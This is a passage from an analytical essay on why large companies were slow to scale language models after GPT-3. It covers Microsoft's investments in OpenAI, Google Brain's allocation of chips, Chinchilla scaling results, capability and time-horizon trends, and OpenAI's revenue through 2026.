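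Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of the laboratories while they competed to build the most impressive game-playing program, and he called that a mistake. He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Then he looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and "got very, very worried".

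Scott's example was BERT-large, the bigger version of the language model that Google had put into search. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Scott could see the results in those products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and he thought Gmail's automatic completion was getting "scarily good".

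A company that needs six months to train a model with 340 million parameters can't train GPT-3, which is 500 times larger, just because it can afford the chips. Scott wrote that Microsoft was short of people as well as machines. It had very good machine learning staff in its search, vision and speech groups, but the core deep learning teams within those groups were very small, and their ambitions had also been constrained. Even with more resources, he wrote, they would have to learn more before they could scale up. He said Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

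Scott was arguing for an investment in OpenAI, so he had a reason to make the gap look wide. But his six-month figure for BERT-large was a specific claim about his own company, and he made it to a chief executive who could easily have checked it. Nadella forwarded the email that evening to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained why he wanted "to do this" and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered.

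A year before GPT-3, the two most senior people on the question at Microsoft had grasped much of the case for scaling, but they lacked the ability to do it themselves. This fits badly with Jones's view that companies with enough money only needed to realise that scaling worked.

### The billion dollars and what followed

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. In return it received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, and an option to invest another $1 billion. Because it supplied 85% of the partners' money, it also had an effective veto over major decisions.

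Gates opposed the deal and, according to Nadella's testimony, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Windows Central reports that Gates viewed the investment as a waste, but this is second-hand. Nadella's account is also only his recollection of Gates's opinion, and it describes an objection to OpenAI as a partner more than to large models. Nadella testified that he and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. He had an interest in saying so after the investment had succeeded, though Scott's email supports him on the importance of language models.

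Hood's reasoning was more ordinary. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, but she noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make most of its money by selling it cloud computing. The investment was less of a gamble on scaling than its size suggests, since Microsoft was also gaining a large customer.

In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs, the same number OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Microsoft had struggled with BERT-large, but it now had one of the world's largest AI machines and OpenAI's researchers to use it.

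Microsoft, one of the three companies in Jones's budget calculation, also reacted to GPT-3 sooner than outsiders knew. In March 2021, eight months after Jones's post, it closed a second investment in OpenAI of up to $2 billion, which it disclosed only in January 2023. But the money funded OpenAI's work in general, and OpenAI's next very large training run did not finish until August 2022.

The third round, of $10 billion, followed in January 2023 and brought the total to about $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same total. The two companies had begun negotiating the round the previous summer, before ChatGPT existed as a product. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had told her $100 million of revenue was important for getting Microsoft to keep investing. Her testimony is therefore only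 secondhand evidence of what Nadella and Scott demanded. If the account is right, Microsoft behaved as Christiano would have expected, raising its stake in steps and asking for income before the largest one.

### Google had enough chips for a GPT-3

Scott's email implies that Google was years ahead of Microsoft, so lack of skill can't explain why Google did not train a GPT-3 first. Neither can lack of hardware. Google's largest published runs at the time used 1,024 of its own TPU chips, and by Patterson and colleagues' measurements each did 34 to 48 trillion operations a second. At those speeds, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken

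3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1,024 × 34 to 48 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.4 to 9.0 million seconds,

or 74 to 104 days. Google could have trained a model of GPT-3's size in about three months without linking more chips than it already had. DeepMind, which also trained on TPUs, soon did so with Gopher.

Nvidia's chip supply was a tighter limit for everyone else, but only at the hundredfold scale Jones had in mind. It would have made his forecast hard to meet in 2020 and 2021, but does not explain why so few companies attempted something ten times the size of GPT-3. OpenAI had obtained the newer Nvidia chips it needed for GPT-4 by 2022, so a determined buyer could get them.

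### How Google Brain shared out its chips

David Luan was roughly the thirtieth person hired at OpenAI, where he became vice president of engineering. He then led Google's language model work for a year. He explained Google's delay in a podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*.

Luan said he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because Google had the computing power and the people who had invented the underlying technology. One of them, transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer, had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters. Luan assumed Google would scale up first.

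When Luan moved to Google, he found what he called the Brain Credit Marketplace. Each researcher received credits and used them to buy chip time at prices set by supply and demand. A very large job needed far more credits than one person had, and Luan said that anyone who wanted to run one had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. He thought that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, it "would have destroyed us".

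A market of this kind is a reasonable way to divide chips among many small experiments, because researchers spend their credits on the work they expect the most from. It works badly for a single project that is useful only at full size. If each of 20 researchers independently has a 70% chance of agreeing to give up their share, the chance that all of them agree is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. The real odds would be better, because colleagues influence one another and others could take their place, but mild doubts among many people still act as a veto in such a market.

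Luan saw the marketplace firsthand only during his year at Google, his account of the company during GPT-3's training is partly inference, and he was explaining a contest that his own side had won. Other evidence supports his account, though. Shazeer told Business Insider (2023) that Daniel De Freitas, the engineer behind Google's chatbot, "did not get a lot of headcount". De Freitas had started the chatbot as a 20% project, which Google staff may pursue in part of their working time, and recruited helpers who neglected their regular jobs for it. Google Brain's purpose may have mattered too, since a lab meant to attract scientists has good reason to let each of them run their own experiments. In Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?*, a former researcher there argues that funding well-known scientists helped Google hire thousands of other engineers, and believes that his own team,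 which applied machine learning to smell, was partly a prestige project.

Press reports also describe an internal memo in which Shazeer urged Google to build much larger language models. These reports are hearsay, and Luan's recollection of a talk on the same theme is somewhat better evidence. Either account, if accurate, would show that scaling had support inside Google Brain, a point missing from Gwern's description of the lab as too practical for such speculation.

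Google's mixture-of-experts models let researchers build larger networks without using a much larger share of the chips. GShard translated 100 languages into English, so Gwern was probably right that Google had its translation service in mind. Shazeer also co-wrote Switch Transformer, which passed a trillion parameters with less compute than GPT-3. Google was therefore willing to build enormous networks in 2020, but it did not yet put an enormous amount of computing into one of them.

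It is hard to tell how much of Google's delay came from its organisation and how much from doubt about scaling. The marketplace explains why believers like Shazeer could not act alone. As Luan suggested, a manager with authority over the whole lab could have overruled it, but apparently none did until later. Managers may have doubted scaling, or been reluctant to tell twenty researchers to stop work. Google had found a way around the problem within two years of GPT-3, as PaLM shows.

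### The chatbot that Google kept to itself

In January 2020, Google published a research paper describing De Freitas's chatbot, Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. That was 341 gigabytes of text, 8.5 times as much as GPT-2 was trained on, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*. The magazine wrote that Google had "released" Meena, but Google made only the paper public.

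The most detailed account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The team behind the Meena chatbot wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. His statement about Google's motives is the firmest because he spoke under his own name about a project he had worked on.

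Shazeer then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. He and De Freitas also tried to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai showed a conference two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Unnamed sources told the Journal that Pichai personally asked both men to stay but would not promise a release. They left late that year to found Character, a chatbot company, and Shazeer later said that they had expected "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

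Google had reasons to be cautious about releasing a chatbot. Microsoft had withdrawn one called Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Google was in a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied firing her. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* also connects the caution about Meena with criticism of Google over its ethics researchers, although Google first turned the team down before that dispute began, if Nemade's dates are right. LaMDA-based tools also made up restaurants, and a Google spokesman gave a more technical reason for the caution, that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

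The claim that Google was protecting its search advertising has weaker support. The Journal attributes it to unnamed current and former employees and others familiar with the company. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, said openly in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that Google was unwilling to undermine its existing revenue, and he denied that it had been cautious. But he had left to start a competing company, and Scott's email shows that Google was quick to put BERT into search when it improved the results. The claim is plausible, because a chatbot that answers directly might cost Google advertising revenue in a way that better rankings do not. But none of these accounts includes a document in which an executive makes that argument.

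OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pichai responded in December with a "code red" to focus Google on generative AI. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built partly on the technology it had held back. The company said that it often reassessed its conditions for release and wanted Bard in testers' hands even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA's known faults can't have disappeared in ten weeks, but waiting had become riskier for Google. Its earlier refusals to release the technology were therefore at least partly a choice about risk.

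Caution about releasing models probably limited training only indirectly. Google kept giving LaMDA more computing power while refusing to release it, and it trained PaLM before it had any chatbot on the market. But a company that won't sell a model earns nothing from it and learns little about what customers would pay, which makes a training run ten times larger harder to justify. This is an inference from the order of events, since nobody in these accounts describes an executive refusing a training run for fear of publicity.

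### Which explanation each record supports

| Record | Basis | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft emails, 2017–18 | Written at the time; selected for Musk's case | Disbelief in OpenAI, and cost |
| Scott's email, 2019 | Written at the time; heavily redacted | Lack of technical skill, and small teams |
| Nadella on Gates | Testimony about another person's view | A preference for building in-house |
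| Luan on chip credits | First-hand for his year at Google | Internal organisation |
| Shazeer on De Freitas's staffing | Account by a close colleague | Internal organisation |
| Shazeer's memo | Hearsay | Against general disbelief at Google |
| Nemade on Meena | First-hand and named | Fear of harm to users and reputation |
| Threat to search advertising | Unnamed staff, and Suleyman as a competitor | Fear for the search business, weakly |

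Microsoft's reasons are fairly clear. Its executives doubted OpenAI until 2018, were convinced by mid-2019, and then paid OpenAI to do what their own staff could not yet do. Gwern's explanation, that the companies lacked conviction, fits Microsoft during the earlier period of doubt but not from mid-2019 onward.

Google took 23 months to publish a dense model larger than GPT-3, though DeepMind did so sooner with Gopher. The evidence suggests that the delay was mainly due to how Google Brain divided its chips, and doubt among managers is a likely reason nobody changed the system sooner. Google then took another 20 months to release a model with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute. It had already shown that it could do large runs, and its refusal to release chatbots probably mattered more in this second period, because it kept the company from learning how many people wanted one.

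### Meta and Amazon

Meta's 2022 copy of GPT-3 was a research project. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Mark Zuckerberg brought the company's generative AI work into one product group, and large spending increases followed from 2024. The timing suggests that ChatGPT did more than any research result to persuade Meta to treat language models as a business.

Amazon had a chance to partner with OpenAI before Microsoft did. OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Altman's explanation to Musk for leaving, which gives only OpenAI's side, was that Amazon was being difficult about the terms, especially over marketing, and that its service wasn't very good technically. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and became its main cloud provider.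 Microsoft had made a similar deal with OpenAI four years earlier, investing in a small laboratory that would also be a large customer for its data centers.

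## What the larger training runs delivered

The companies lost something by holding back only if more spending would have produced a much more capable model. Jones assumed it would, because in an AI overhang the method is already public and only the spending is missing. In March 2022, 20 months after his post, researchers at DeepMind showed that the public method had a serious flaw.

### The error in the recipe

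Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger network and more text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. With all three, they found that parameters and text should grow in nearly equal proportion as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

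The older advice was wrong partly because of the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the model considerably. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and judged shorter training by the losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short training look worse than it was. As a result, a small network trained for a long time seemed best at small budgets, and the ideal network size seemed to grow faster with the budget than it really does. Most of their models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

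Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
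| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions, 64 examples) | 71.2% | 61.3% | 72.3% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early. GPT-3 nearly matched Chinchilla on the last two tests in the table, so the benefit of better training varied a lot by task. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the full-scale comparison rests on a single pair of models.

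### What a hundredfold run would have wasted

In their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to all their runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the text does. For GPT-3 the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. (GPT-3's measured loss was 1.73, but on different text, so only comparisons within the formula mean anything.) About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from too little text, which is why a far smaller network that reads more can match it with a third of the compute.

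Gwern's budget of $10 million to $100 million was for training a larger network on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, which could therefore have removed at most 0.06. Microsoft and Nvidia came close to trying this with Megatron-Turing NLG, which had three times GPT-3's parameters and was trained on slightly less text. Chinchilla, trained with about two-thirds as much compute, beat it on three of the four common-sense tests with scores for both models.

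A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have done better, because even the older recipe called for some additional training text. A company following Kaplan and colleagues would have built a network of about 5 trillion parameters and trained it on 1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that, with slightly more compute, the best network would have 520 billion parameters and train on 11 trillion tokens. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.89 for the older design, and a well-balanced run would reach the same loss with about 7% of the compute.

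That 7% depends on constants that other researchers dispute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly and that the stated error margins were far too narrow. Its own fit has a floor of 1.82 and agrees better with the other two methods. The table shows both calculations with each set of constants, with the hundredfold run priced at $500 million.

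| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute needed to match GPT-3 | 33% of GPT-3's | About 60% of GPT-3's |
| Compute needed to match a hundredfold run on the older recipe | 7% of that run | About 20% of that run |
| Cost of the matching run | $35 million | $100 million |

On either set, a run costing at most $100 million could have matched the $500 million one. Neither figure is precise, since the experiments included no network larger than 16 billion parameters and the older recipe calls for 5 trillion. The model would also have been expensive to use, because running costs rise with parameters and it would have had about 29 times as many as GPT-3.

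There was therefore unused capability in 2020, but much of it depended on a better training method, which a company could have found with little compute. In the second of the three sets of experiments, no run used more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of GPT-3's compute. A wealthy company in a hurry would probably have skipped those experiments. The better method also needed several trillion tokens of text, while Common Crawl was thought to hold about 410 billion. But DeepMind drew Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection it had used for Gopher, so a company could have obtained enough text for a moderately larger run.

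Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this ratio only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. A developer with many customers may train a smaller network for much longer because it costs less to run.

### A jump or a slope

Jones expected AI capability to jump once companies spent more on training. Two measures cover most of the period since GPT-4, and neither shows a jump close to a hundredfold.

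The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary language models and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers make them by further training a finished language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer passes a check.

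Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted later results best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times steeper. The jump was modest, with the line for reasoning models starting at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, about 4.7 points above the other line, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data do not settle whether there was a sudden break or a gradual acceleration.

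The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. Its record before reasoning models covers only about a year, so a break would be hard to see. But the other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in law or management could have been slower without this showing in the index. The overall index score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

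The index also starts too late to reliably measure the most relevant step, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 67 times GPT-3's compute, the closest match to Jones's hundredfold project, but Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a measure that covers earlier models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and research. On METR's first set of tasks, the time horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4. That is a 33-fold increase in 34 months, with GPT-3.5 in between, as Christiano would have expected.

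These figures give a rough size for Jones's overhang. The horizon doubled about every seven months over METR's longer record, so a 33-fold increase equals almost three years of progress. A company that had built a model like GPT-4 in 2021 would have made most of that progress at once. This estimate is generous because GPT-4 benefited from two further years of research. OpenAI also began the run after Hoffmann and colleagues had published, though it has not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much text it used.

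On the newer task set, introduced in January by METR (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR later estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Growth has been fast but has come in many steps. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by others are closer to four months.

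The most recent values are the least reliable because METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for paid work. METR initially estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, later corrected downward, but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour and 3 minutes.

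### The thousandfold mark

Jones predicted that if a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 was obviously better than people at a wide range of work, investment would continue, and that otherwise progress would slow. xAI's Grok 3 passed the 1,000-fold mark in February 2025.

| Model | Date | Training compute, multiple of GPT-3 | Capabilities index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 67 | 126.2 |
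| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 121 | 129.0 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Undisclosed | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 204 | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 1,460 | 139.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 480 | 143.0 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 1,590 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Undisclosed | 166 |

Grok 3 was not the best model available, since o1 had scored higher two months before. Among models released that month, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon METR measured, 60 minutes, meaning it could finish an hour's programming work about half the time. This was useful but far from obvious superiority. Models also did poorly on research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems.

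The size of the training runs explains little of the ranking in the table. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored three points higher, probably with a fraction of the training compute. The exact fraction is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred GPT-4.5's compute from its test scores, which also means that GPT-4.5 can't serve as evidence of how scores rise with compute. But GPT-4.5's compute would have to be about eight times the estimate for GPT-5 to have used more than Grok 4.

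The index rose 40 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. At 6 points a year, the rate for ordinary language models, it would have risen 21. By this crude calculation, newer methods may have added about half of the gain. The earlier rate already included better methods as well as larger runs, so the calculation does not isolate the effect of training compute. It is also unknown how the larger undisclosed runs of 2026 contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to pre-training (the long run on text), reinforcement learning and alignment work together.

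Reinforcement learning started with so little compute that a developer could multiply it many times over without making the whole project much larger. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and can only grow as fast as the total. The capabilities index showed no slowdown by September 2026. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models up to June, gives 165.3 for the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the corrected version of the FrontierMath tier.

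Extra money helped pay for these methods, mostly by funding experiments. OpenAI used about nine-tenths of its 2024 research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. Jones had pictured the money going into one enormous model, but the year's largest gain came from spending it differently.

Progress kept the faster pace that reasoning models had set since late 2024 and did not slow at the thousandfold mark. Models were still not obviously superior to people at most work, however, so neither of the outcomes Jones described had occurred. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office in late 2026. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. One research institute's work is a small sample, but it is closer than a benchmark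 to what Jones meant by economic activity. Investment continued anyway, because customers were willing to pay for models that fell well short of superiority.

### Whether the value was immediate

Jones had claimed that GPT-3's economic value was immediate, but its early sales were small. OpenAI began selling access in 2020 and said in March 2021 that more than 300 applications were using it. Press reports put the company's revenue for 2022 at about $30 million. That was six times the usual estimate of GPT-3's training cost, before the cost of serving customers, so the model may have justified its training run. The same revenue was only 6% of the cost of a run 100 times larger.

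ChatGPT changed this within a year of its release in November 2022. The figures below are annualized (recent monthly sales scaled up to a full year), except for 2022, which is the year's total. Those for 2023 to 2025 come from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer.

| Date | OpenAI's revenue, yearly rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | About $30 million |
| 2023 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion |
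| 2025 | Over $20 billion |
| August 2026 | Just over $40 billion |
| September 2026 | About $50 billion |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion |

Revenue grew much more abruptly than capability did. More than half of its growth since 2022, on a logarithmic scale, came in 2023, although comparing a full year with a year-end rate exaggerates the increase. By Christiano's tripling test, this growth supports Jones. But the jump came three years after GPT-3, and a bigger training run did not cause it. It followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, a free web product that ran on GPT-3.5, an improved relative of GPT-3 trained to hold a conversation. Much of the value Jones saw in GPT-3 was therefore probably real in 2020, but it became obvious only after OpenAI released a product.

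OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's was about $17 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

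Investors valued the companies on the scale of the trillion-dollar prize that Jones had used to justify a $1 billion bet. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was seeking $1.4 trillion in its stock-market listing. These valuations reflected hopes of future profit, and there was little profit yet. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Anthropic lost $567 million, though it reported an operating margin of 15% after its own adjustments.

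Some of the competition that Jones expected to matter only in the longer run had arrived by 2026. OpenAI won back customers partly by cutting prices aggressively, and Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. The effect of price competition is hard to separate from that of heavy spending on compute, which would have caused OpenAI losses even at higher prices. Demand was also less certain than the growth rates suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales had not grown in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.
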